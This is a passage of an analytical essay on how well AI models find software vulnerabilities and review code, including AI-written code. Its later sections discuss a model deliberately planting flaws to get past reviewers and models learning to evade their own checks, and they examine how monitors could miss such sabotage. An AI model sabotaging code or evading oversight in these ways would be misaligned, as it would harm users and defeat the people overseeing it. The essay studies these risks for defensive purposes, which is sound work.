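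Security experts also disagree about whether Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that it does and criticizes Anthropic for withholding details, but his short post offers no comparison. Carlini and colleagues report a test on roughly a thousand projects in which Mythos caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Opus 4.6 caused at most about 275. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which the company says is even better at finding vulnerabilities.

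### Why models can find so much and still score badly

On paired tests, even strong models often flag both the vulnerable function and its patched version. Yet models have also found thousands of real flaws, including some that experts had missed for decades. These results are compatible because paired tests measure whether a model can tell vulnerable code from patched code, which is different from finding flaws.

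A search can succeed after many failures. In Heelan's first experiment, o3 found the flaw in 8% of runs. If each run has an 8% chance, ten runs have a 57% chance of finding it at least once, and 28 runs have a 90% chance. Those 28 runs would also produce about eight false reports. If a program can test each report by triggering the flaw, the false ones waste only computing time. Scores on a paired test don't reflect this, since every wrong verdict counts against the model.

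A model searching a project can also skip code. Mythos starts with the files that seem most likely to contain flaws and never has to declare the rest safe. In a paired test, the reviewer must judge every function, including the patched ones, where models do worst.

Finally, a list of discoveries doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the search missed. Nobody knows how many remain in OpenBSD, so nobody can calculate Mythos's recall there. In the test with 265 known vulnerabilities, the best agent missed 73, but it would still have looked impressive if the study had published only the 192 it found.

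A long list of real flaws is enough for someone trying to attack a system or make it somewhat safer, but an auditor deciding whether a particular piece of code is safe to use also needs to know the miss rate.

It's also hard to say how much of this success is due to reasoning. GPT-5.4 found 66 of the 110 known C and C++ vulnerabilities when it ran inside Codex, but only 2 inside RepoAudit, a specialized detector with a more rigid procedure. Since the model was the same, the difference comes from the system around it. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos's abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, but don't separate the effects of the three.

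Heelan's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, because o3 had no tools. But he selected the code, named the type of flaw and compared models that differ in more than their reasoning. In SBVUL, researchers changed only the effort setting, but Opus used some of the extra effort to make more tool calls, so that comparison doesn't isolate reasoning either.

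## Reviewing code that an AI wrote

Most of the flaws in the tests so far are human mistakes. Models now write a lot of code, and the most convenient reviewer is often another copy of the same model. That copy might catch an error on a second look, or miss it for the same reason the first copy made it.

### How often AI-written code is vulnerable

Veracode (2026) provides the most regular measurements, though it sells tools for finding security flaws and so stands to gain from alarming numbers. It gives models ordinary programming tasks without mentioning security, then checks their code for four kinds of flaw. In October, the code passed 62% of the time on average. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared the top score of 73%.

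The average had been 56% in July. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) points out that nearly all of the gain came from one kind of flaw. That flaw must be log injection, which lets an attacker write false entries into a program's records, because the other three scores rose by three points at most. Models avoided weak cryptography 87% of the time and SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, 84% of the time. They avoided cross-site scripting only 18% of the time.

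An academic study, *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026), found similarly poor results with older tools. The researchers gave 81 Python tasks to seven tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3. All seven wrote vulnerable code, and most of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. However, the severity mainly reflects the choice of tasks. The prompts came from a set designed to invite particular weaknesses, and 75 of the 81 targeted a weakness that the researchers rate as high or critical.

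They also had GPT-4o look for six of the 12 kinds of weakness, because the static analyser CodeQL couldn't find them. GPT-4o was therefore reviewing its own code as well as the other code, and the counts depend partly on how accurate its reviews were.

Tasks like these leave room for a flaw by design, so the failure rates say little about the base rate in ordinary AI-written code. A figure from real projects is lower. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, cite Fu and colleagues (2025), who found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets that AI tools had written in GitHub projects. (A weakness isn't always exploitable.)

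It isn't clear that people write more secure code than AI models do. Of the earlier studies that Morkonda and colleagues review, one found that developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code, and another found no significant difference. A third compared code written entirely by models with code written by people and found the two about equally secure.

### Models reviewing their own code

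Can a model recognize a vulnerability that it has just written? Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, tested this using flaws that their own company's tool, COBALT, had found. Many of them involve a line like this one, which reserves memory for `n` whole numbers:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

An `int` usually takes 4 bytes, so the program requests 4 × `n` bytes. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap round to zero at 2³². If `n` is 2³⁰ + 1, then 4 × `n` is 2³² + 4, which wraps to 4. The program reserves 4 bytes and then tries to store over a billion numbers in them. This is the same kind of overflow as in `store_name`, but here the buffer is too small because the multiplication wrapped.

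The tool COBALT searches code for suspicious patterns, turns them into formulas where it can, and uses a solver called Z3 to look for a value that triggers the error. If Z3 finds one, the flaw counts as proven. Seven models wrote 3,500 pieces of code for security-sensitive tasks. COBALT flagged 55.8% of the pieces and proved a flaw in up to 1,055.

"Proven" is a strong word for this, because Z3 shows that some value of `n` makes the multiplication overflow, but not that an attacker can choose `n`. The formula also assumes 32-bit arithmetic. Most current computers do this multiplication in 64 bits, where the same `n` causes no overflow. Blain and Noiseux did run code to test seven of the findings, not all of them memory errors, and triggered faulty behavior in six.

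For the self-review, they used a smaller, earlier set of code from five models. They gave each model its own code back, asked it to look for security vulnerabilities, and counted how often it called the code vulnerable:

| Model | Own vulnerable code flagged |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 |
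| All five | 70 of 89 (79%) |

The test included no safe code, so it measures recall but not false alarms. Mistral may have scored perfectly because it understood all 17 flaws, or because it flags everything, like the `memcpy` reviewer. Blain and Noiseux don't say whether a model had to name the proven flaw, so some of the 70 may be right for the wrong reason.

Models recognize 79% of these flaws in review yet produce vulnerable code 55.8% of the time. The paper concludes that models know about the flaws but fail to use that knowledge when they write code. But the two percentages can't be compared, because the 79% is a share of vulnerable code and the 55.8% is a share of all code.

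The conclusion may still be right. Telling the models to follow good security practice while writing lowered the share of vulnerable code only from 64.8% to 60.8%, possibly because the researchers also told them to output code without commentary, which left them little room to reason in writing first. A review is written reasoning, so the same model may do better at it.

Static analysis did far worse, with six tools together catching 2 of the 90 proven flaws in this set and CodeQL catching none. The comparison favours COBALT, because COBALT chose the flaws, but it suggests that a model's review can add something to the usual tools. How much it adds depends on the number of false alarms, which nobody counted.

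### Bringing in a second model

If a model misses some of its own errors, a different model might catch them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared review by the same model with review by a different one on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. Only ten were code, and the rest were technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, such as a wrong fact, an inconsistency or a missing function, and few of these would count as vulnerabilities.

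Opus reviewed the work in several ways, including in the same conversation and in a new session. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed it too. These are the results of combining two reviews, where the reviewers saw only the finished work:

| Reviewers | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 twice, in new sessions | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (57%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52%) |

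(One GPT-5.4 session failed, so the last row leaves out one piece of work. On the same 145 errors, the mixed pair found 82.)

The mixed pair clearly beat two reviews by Opus. Its lead over two reviews by GPT-5.4 was only six errors, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 may be the better reviewer here, in which case most of the gain comes from using it rather than from mixing models.

The results for code suggest the opposite. A single Opus review in a new session had an F1 of 41% on the ten pieces of code, compared with 30% for GPT-5.4 with the same prompt and 37% when GPT-5.4 also saw the original request. Opus found slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.4 did when it saw the request, but a larger share of Opus's reports were correct. The code contained only 50 errors and there was no significance test, so these results are weak support for Song's advice to prefer same-model review for code.

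Opus reviewed its work about as well in a new session (F1 of 28.6%) as in the conversation where it had done the work (27.1%). When it reviewed the work a second time in that same conversation, it found fewer errors, more of its reports were wrong, and its F1 fell to 21.7%. At least in this test, a second review by the same reviewer was not a substitute for a review by a different one.

Song reports serious problems with the data. The records of Opus's reviews contain no raw output, because another Claude session copied the findings into files. In one run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so Song excluded that run and treats the other Opus records as unverified. The program that matched findings to errors can credit a finding that has the right line but the wrong explanation. It also compared keywords with Korean text, although many of the Opus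 reviews were in English, so Opus may have received too little credit.

Opus's results also varied a lot. It found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors in its three runs in new sessions. The table uses the best run, but that choice doesn't explain the mixed pair's advantage. Across the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, while pairs of Opus reviews found 30% to 43%.

A more basic limitation is that Opus planted the errors on purpose, and deliberate errors may be quite unlike those a model makes without noticing. *Broken by Default* used accidental flaws but never had one model review another's code. Neither study therefore shows whether a model is worse at finding its own accidental errors than another equally capable model would be.

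### Review agents at Airbnb

Some companies already use agents to review code before it goes into their products. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri work at one of them, Airbnb, and tested its review agent on past vulnerabilities in the company's code. Outside researchers, hired testers and staff had found these vulnerabilities, many of which were failures to check what a user was allowed to do. They don't report how much of the code an AI wrote, but their test shows how such an agent performs on the code it reviews in daily use.

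In one test, the agent reviewed the pull request (a set of changes a developer proposes to add to a project) that had introduced a vulnerability. In the other, it searched the project as it stood just before the fix. It could read files, list folders and search for file names, and it wasn't told whether there was anything to find. GPT-5.5 then judged whether acting on the agent's findings would have largely fixed the known problem.

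| Model | Found in the pull request (of 40) | Found in the project (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 (53%) | 30 (61%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 (33%) | 35 (71%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 (18%) | 18 (37%) |

Only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus on pull requests is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. GPT-5.5 also judged its own findings, which may have improved its results.

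Opus did so badly on pull requests mainly because it examined little of the code. On 12 of the 40, it opened no files and reported nothing. In the project search, it used almost three times as many tool calls as on pull requests and found more. The other two models also searched about twice as much in the project search.

But the instructions also differed. For pull requests, Airbnb told the agent to report only newly introduced flaws and to accept some misses to avoid noise. For the project search, the prompt listed files to audit and included examples of vulnerabilities common at Airbnb. So Sonnet's jump from 33% to 71% may come from more searching, better hints or a lower threshold for reporting flaws.

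The study can't separate these, because it didn't measure false alarms. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri left them out because a finding that matches no known vulnerability may still be real. In the nine projects where Sonnet reported problems but missed the known vulnerability, it reported an average of five per project. The researchers consider these reports useful, but they don't describe checking whether the reports were correct.

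The agents' logs show that when Sonnet missed a flaw that GPT-5.5 caught, it had often noticed something suspicious but stopped investigating after seeing a plausible safeguard nearby, such as a permission check on a neighbouring function. In one case, both models examined code that let anyone trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user. Sonnet called the code unconventional, while GPT-5.5 worked out how an attacker could exploit it.

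GPT-5.5 also missed a flaw, one that Sonnet found reliably. Three times it read a file that loaded data in a well-known unsafe way, which can let an attacker run commands, and reported nothing. This suggests that using both models would catch more flaws than using either alone.

### When every reviewer misses the same flaw

How much an extra reviewer adds depends on whether it misses different flaws. If two reviewers each miss 30% of flaws, and one reviewer's misses have nothing to do with the other's, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. In general, for *N* flaws and reviewers with miss rates *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on up to *m*ₖ:

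expected number missed by all = *N* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₖ

In Song's experiment, Opus missed 94 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, both models would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They both missed 65, somewhat more than chance would predict.

The gap is much wider for real vulnerabilities. In SBVUL, one agent proposes exploitable statements and another verifies them. The proposing agent missed 28 of the 200 vulnerable functions in every configuration that Pinzger and colleagues tried. If the four main configurations had missed functions independently, all four would have missed only about two of the same functions, as would four independent reviewers that each missed about 32%. The actual gap may be even wider, because the four main configurations all missed those 28 functions and may have all missed others.

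Some flaws are harder to find than others, which explains part of the gap without assuming that similar training gave the models a shared blind spot. Suppose that 28 of the functions were so difficult that no reviewer could find the flaw, and that the models' misses on the other 172 were independent. There would still be about 28 functions that every model missed, as there were in the results, even if the models had no blind spot in common.

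Some of the 28 may also be unclear cases. By Ding, Fu and colleagues' own check, 8% to 14% of PrimeVul's labels are wrong, which would be 16 to 28 functions in a sample of 200. People checked the exploitable statements in SBVUL, so its error rate is probably lower, but they can still disagree about which statement causes a real flaw.

A fifth model will probably miss flaws in many of the same functions, so why the models miss them hardly matters when deciding whether to pay for another one. The reason matters more when choosing between another model and a different kind of check. If the models share a blind spot, a person or a tool that runs the program might catch what they all miss, but people may also miss flaws that are simply hard to find.

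There is separate evidence that models make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would explain. They found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. The second finding is a worrying sign for having a model review its own code.

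Song cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who compared over 350 models and got a similar result. On one set of benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time. Both studies relied heavily on multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how far the pattern extends to vulnerability detection.

Even so, two models usually differ more than two runs of one model. In Song's data, two Opus sessions shared 52% of their combined finds, while Opus and a model from another company shared 37% to 46%. Adding a second model therefore helps, but far less than the multiplication implies.

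### Who wrote it, and what the last scan found

Along with the code, an AI reviewer often sees other information, such as the author's name, a description of the change or the result of an earlier scan. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found that this information can change the reviewer's verdict even though it has no effect on what the code does.

Eight models reviewed the 435 pairs in PrimeVul's test set, with one sentence in the prompt changed at a time. In one comparison, the prompt attributed the code to either a principal security engineer who used to work on Google's vulnerability research team or a newly hired junior developer. In another, it gave the result of an earlier automated analysis, either "safe" or "vulnerable". In a third, it stressed either the delays that false alarms cause or the damage a missed vulnerability can do.

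The table shows how many percentage points the alarming version added, compared with the reassuring one. The first number in each cell is the change in recall and the second is the change in the false-alarm rate:

| Model | Junior developer, not expert | Earlier result "vulnerable", not "safe" | Danger of misses, not of delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models (average) | +18 / +19 | +19 / +17 | +29 / +30 |
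| GPT-5.2 | −4 / −6 | −9 / −11 | +21 / +22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 / −2 | +28 / +32 | +14 / +19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 / +3 | +4 / +5 | +20 / +21 |

The two numbers in each cell are always close, so the context mostly changes how often a model flags code and has little effect on its net score.

The author's identity had a large effect on the open models but little on the three commercial ones. GPT-5.2 flagged slightly more code when it was attributed to an expert. The attribution changed its verdict on nine vulnerable functions from "safe" to "vulnerable", but the model identified the real flaw in only two of them. In most of the open models, attributing code to an expert lowered recall more than attributing it to a junior developer raised it.

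Telling a model about an earlier verdict has a larger effect. Sonnet 4.6's detection rate rose 28 percentage points when it was told that a previous analysis had called the code vulnerable, but its false alarm rate rose even more. When one agent checks another's work, it may therefore simply follow the first agent's verdict if it can see it. GPT-5.2 shifted in the opposite direction, so the direction of the effect in one model doesn't predict the direction in another.

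Changing the code author's identity had the largest effect on detection of subtle flaws. The researchers sorted common weaknesses into those with a recognizable pattern and those that require following a program's state, such as dividing by a number that might be zero. Recall moved by an average of 17 points for weaknesses that require following state and 9 points for those with a recognizable pattern. An outside hint can sway the model when the code alone doesn't settle whether there is a flaw.

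All of the authors in these prompts were people, so the experiment didn't test how a reviewer responds when told that an AI wrote the code. That label might make a reviewer more suspicious, and the results above suggest that a more suspicious reviewer would flag more safe code along with more vulnerable code.

### Whether more thinking removes the bias

If quick judgments cause these biases, more reasoning might reduce them. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this idea on 30 management decisions, not on code. Each decision came in two versions that differed only in something irrelevant, such as a number mentioned beforehand or a choice of words. The model answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options, and the size of the bias was the shift in its average answer:

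bias = (average answer with the irrelevant detail − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

On an 11-point scale, a bias of 0.1 is a shift of one option. (Kraishan also adjusts the sign so that a positive score means a shift in the direction that people usually show.)

Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning. The size of their shift was 0.031 larger on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The bias did not reliably shrink in any of the four reasoning models as they used more tokens.

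The experiment doesn't settle the question for code review. GPT-5.1 used only about 117 tokens of reasoning whenever thinking was on, regardless of the limit Kraishan set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. A reviewer that follows `n` through several files writes far more than that, and the code contains evidence that could override the hint, which is often missing in a management decision. Kraishan also cites a larger comparison in which two reasoning models resisted changes of wording better than other models but had no similar advantage on other biases.

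Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering looked more promising than extra thinking. When Kraishan tried this, the irrelevant number had less influence in all five decisions of that type, but five decisions are too few to be sure (p = 0.057). For code review, a simpler remedy is to leave out the author's name and the earlier verdict, which the reviewer doesn't need in order to judge the code.

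### Can agents replace human reviewers?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents are now good enough for most teams to stop requiring a person to review each change. He presents no new experiment, but his argument has several parts:

- Human review is expensive. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working time on it, and changes may wait a day or more.
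- It was never very good at finding deep errors. Studies at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements.
- It works even less well on AI-written code, which looks tidy and comes in large amounts. Reviewers fall behind, approve whatever passes its tests, and give a false sense of safety.
- An agent can read the whole project, run the tests and try a fix, at any hour and on every change.

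He would keep people for high-risk changes, major design decisions and code for which the law requires a responsible person.

Monperrus's point about volume is hard to dispute. If models write several times as much code, the same number of people can't read all of it carefully. But the weakness of human review doesn't show that agents review code well. Monperrus relies on SWE-bench, where agents now fix over 80% of reported bugs in Python projects. Those agents have a description of the bug and have to make the tests pass, whereas a security reviewer has no description and the vulnerable code usually passes its tests already.

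He also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, meaning that the same code always gets the same review. The experiments here contradict that, since Opus found 56 of Song's planted errors in one run and 29 in another.

Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may approve a flawed change without any sign of doubt, and that a reviewer from the same family as the model that wrote the code may miss the same flaws. He proposes requiring several independent agents to approve a change before it goes in. But a flaw that no agent notices will still pass, and every SBVUL configuration missed the same 28 functions.

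Requiring agreement also increases false alarms, since any one agent can block a change. At its highest effort setting, Opus 5.5 flagged 54% of the patched functions in SBVUL. Two such reviewers with independent errors would both clear only 0.46 × 0.46 = 21% of safe functions like these. Someone would then have to review the rest, which would bring back the queue that Monperrus wants to remove.

Every vulnerability in Airbnb's test had reached the company's live code, so whatever review it received at the time had failed to stop it. GPT-5.5 found 21 of 40 such vulnerabilities in the pull requests, which is a good reason to add an agent to code review. The result doesn't justify removing human reviewers, because the test leaves out every flaw they caught before release. To compare agents and human reviewers fairly, a company would have to give both the same unreviewed changes.

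Monperrus proposes dividing the work by risk, with agents approving routine changes such as small features and updates to outside components. This also requires a way to tell which changes are risky. At Airbnb, routine changes were the ones Opus 4.7 was most likely to approve without opening a file. These included one-line edits, new settings and added components, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri report that missing permission checks most often enter the code unnoticed through such changes.

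## When the author may want the flaw to go unseen

Nearly all the flaws in the tests so far were accidents, such as a forgotten check or a misjudged length, that nobody was trying to hide. But an author can put a flaw into code deliberately, for example to get into a system later. Anthropic, which uses Claude to help develop later versions of Claude, acknowledges that in the worst case its models might deliberately insert bugs into code. A detection rate measured on accidents may not hold for flaws planted on purpose.

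### Why an average can mislead

Suppose a reviewer finds 90% of flaws of a common kind and 20% of flaws of a rare kind, and that nine in ten accidental flaws are of the common kind. Its overall recall is:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

A test on accidental flaws would correctly measure the reviewer's recall as 83%. But if an author always picks the rare kind of flaw, the same reviewer finds only 20% of them, even though its ability hasn't declined.

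How far recall falls depends on how much the author knows. If a share *s* of the author's flaws are of the rare kind, recall is 0.9 − 0.7*s*. If the author doesn't know what the reviewer misses and picks either kind with equal probability, recall would be 55%.

The same arithmetic applies to gains from reasoning. If longer reasoning raised recall on the common kind to 95% but left recall on the rare kind unchanged, the average would rise to 87.5%, but an author who picked the rare kind would be no more likely to be caught. Gains in SBVUL were also uneven, with about 11 of the 15 extra finds at higher effort belonging to one type of flaw.

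### What favours the reviewer

The example assumes that the author knows what the reviewer misses and can freely use it. But a deliberate flaw has to fit into code that somebody asked for, and that code still has to do its job. The flaw is also useless unless the author can trigger it, whereas an accidental flaw may sit where no attacker can reach it. A reviewer that can run the code may therefore be able to find an input that triggers the deliberate flaw, although this can be hard. In SWE-Test, GLM-5.1 found the right input in only 18% of tasks at high effort without feedback.

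The reviewer may also be as capable as the author. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. They argue that checking can take less compute than writing, because writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while a few targeted checks may be enough to show that a change is wrong. Their reviewer found a large share of known serious problems with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. But when they cut its token budget, its recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. Equal ability also doesn't help with flaws that both models tend to miss.

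A third advantage is that the reviewer can run many times. If a recall of 20% means that each run has a 20% chance of finding any given rare flaw, repeated runs help, as they did in Heelan's search with o3. But it could also mean that the reviewer finds the same fifth of these flaws every time, and then ten runs find no more than one does. Repeated runs also produce more false alarms.

Combining the runs well can limit this problem. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a test by Zeng and colleagues on 1,000 pull requests, in which combining several reviews raised F1 by up to 44%. This is encouraging for ordinary review, but it doesn't show which of the two meanings of "20%" better fits flaws that reviewers rarely find.

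### CriticGPT

OpenAI published an early experiment with deliberately planted bugs in 2024. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviewed Python code written by ChatGPT. These models are now far out of date, but the design is still instructive:

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review.
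2. Models wrote several critiques of the edited code. The contractors rated them, partly on whether they mentioned the planted bug.
3. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that it would rate highly.
4. When reviewing new code, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose one by its predicted rating plus a bonus for each problem it raised.

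The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. This is a mild version of the selection in the example, since it tends to exclude bugs that a reviewer catches every time.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT each caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the same pool of contractors, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and typically spent 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the humans writing shorter reviews, and partly to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries.

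"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" also reports tests on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by accident and a person had already noticed. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these bugs to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The natural bugs were less severe than the planted ones and easier for people to spot.

However, without the search in step 4, training on planted bugs taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. The people who plant bugs for training therefore also influence what the reviewer will overlook.

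CriticGPT invented problems too. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but many more than people did. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, their reviews had fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own and were about as thorough, which made them much more thorough than reviews by people working alone. The contractors often deleted suggested comments and less often added new ones, so they helped mainly by filtering.

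In a side experiment, the researchers trained other models to give only a score for whether somebody had tampered with the code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics that wrote out their objections caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. This bears on whether writing out objections helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of writing because the two kinds of model had different training.

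McAleese and colleagues' least successful experiment may be the most relevant to deliberately chosen flaws. ChatGPT attempted hard programming-contest problems many times, and the researchers paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code, and critiques from an early critic model did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because the solutions came from a very large number of attempts, while each solution got only one critique. The errors were unintentional, yet the critic couldn't spot them. The researchers did not test whether giving the critic much more computation would have fixed this.

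### What followed

CriticGPT reviewed only short pieces of code, but the reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe can read the whole project and run code. In their tests, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had these abilities. OpenAI now uses a specially trained version on all of its own pull requests.

OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall to keep developers' trust. The reviewer should report a problem only when the expected benefit is positive:

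benefit = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

This makes sense for everyday mistakes, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. But a deliberate flaw may raise only a weak suspicion, and a reviewer tuned this way may not report it. The formula does justify reporting weaker suspicions when missing a flaw would do more harm.

Trębacz and colleagues also watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks. They have no clean way to measure this, so they compare how often developers act on the reviewer's comments. Developers changed the code after 46% of comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and after 53% of comments on human-written ones. The researchers take this as a sign that oversight has not meaningfully weakened. But the reviewer doesn't comment on flaws it misses, so this comparison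 could be reassuring even if the model had learned to avoid its checks.

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the bugs instead of paying people. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) does something similar, with one model inserting bugs into a project and learning to fix them. With a simple prompt, the model inserted mostly superficial one-line bugs, so having a model plant the bugs doesn't guarantee a realistic test.

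### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test on planted vulnerabilities was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. (A later analysis counted 25.)

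The 86% is for all seven systems combined, so a single system would have found fewer flaws. It also covers only flaws that the organisers had made it possible to prove. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues' analysis of the competition's records in *SoK* (2026), the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past vulnerabilities. The organisers also supplied test programs that fed input to the software. A system proved a flaw by finding an input that made the software crash or otherwise misbehave.

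Many of the flaws were not very hard to find. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran a conventional fuzzer, a tool that tries huge numbers of generated inputs, and it found 34 of the 63 under ideal conditions. The organisers had made some of these easy on purpose, to test patching instead of detection. Splitting the results by whether the fuzzer succeeded gives a more useful picture:

| Planted vulnerabilities | Total | Found by at least one team |
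|---|---|---|
| The fuzzer found them | 34 | 32 (94%) |
| The fuzzer missed them | 29 | 22 (76%) |
| All | 63 | 54 (86%) |

(The 32 is what remains of DARPA's 54 after subtracting the 22 that Zhang, Park and colleagues list.)

The 76% is still impressive, and they credit it mainly to language models, which could work out complicated input formats and conditions that random changes rarely satisfy. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that gave the systems a recent code change to examine, much like reviewing a pull request. But the table also shows that the average depends on the mix of flaws, since the same systems would have scored ten points lower if the organisers had planted only flaws that the fuzzer missed.

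The competition doesn't show how much reasoning contributed. Trail of Bits, which came second, avoided high-end reasoning models because it believed cheaper models would be good enough if it split the work into well-defined steps. Its rank isn't good evidence for that view, since the ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running, and the Trail of Bits system seems to have stopped partway through.

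### Planted backdoors and reasoning effort

A backdoor is a hidden way into a program, usually put there deliberately. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, planted some in open-source server software and asked models to find them in the compiled programs, without the source code. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49%. Models also reported nonexistent problems in 28% of tests on clean programs. The researchers say that the backdoors were not particularly sophisticated and that a skilled person could have found them fairly easily.

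The results table in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's website, lists two models at more than one level of effort. This makes it a rare source of evidence on whether more reasoning helps with deliberate flaws:

| Model | Effort | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | not stated | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | xhigh | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | not stated | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | high | 14% |
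| GPT-5.4 | xhigh | 18% |

Both models did much better at the highest setting, and GPT-5.2 Codex raised no false alarms there, so it did not improve by flagging everything. However, the benchmark has only 33 tasks, some of which contain no backdoor. The agents could also use software tools, so extra effort may have meant more searching as well as more thinking. Effort is only part of the explanation, because the older GPT-5.2 Codex did far better than GPT-5.4 at the same setting. The table includes no models from after spring 2026, and current ones may do better. Compiled programs are harder to read than the source code that a reviewer usually gets.

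False alarms are a bigger problem for deliberate flaws than for accidental ones, because deliberate flaws are presumably much rarer. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors and flagged 17% of clean programs. If one program in 1,000 had a backdoor, a reviewer with those rates would raise about 350 false alarms for each backdoor it found.

### Why planted flaws are an imperfect stand-in

People who plant flaws for a test want to measure reviewers fairly, so they need flaws that they can describe and show to work, and that a good reviewer has some chance of finding. Someone who instead wants a flaw to survive review may spend far more time on a single one.

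Planted flaws can also be easier to find than accidental ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of computing time on programs with planted bugs. The fuzzers found most of the planted bugs in many of the programs, but none of the 50 known accidental vulnerabilities in the same test set. Automatic tools had inserted most of the planted bugs, and the study involved no language models, so the gap may be different for AI reviewers.

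CriticGPT's planted bugs were harder for people than the natural ones. The two results are compatible because people had already caught the natural bugs in the CriticGPT test, while those in the fuzzing test had proved difficult. How hard planted flaws seem depends partly on which accidental flaws researchers compare them with.

The reason for a verdict also matters when the author may be malicious, since a reviewer can reject a harmful change over a harmless detail and miss the real flaw, which can then remain in the next version. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 89 malicious pull requests and 50 harmless ones. It checks separately whether the reviewer blocked the change, named the actual vulnerability and backed this up with evidence from the code.

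None of these tests had an author who was really trying to get a flaw past the reviewer and stood to gain from it. So the detection rates of 86% and 49% can't be used as estimates, or even as lower limits, of how often a reviewer would catch such an author's flaws.

### The author's reasoning

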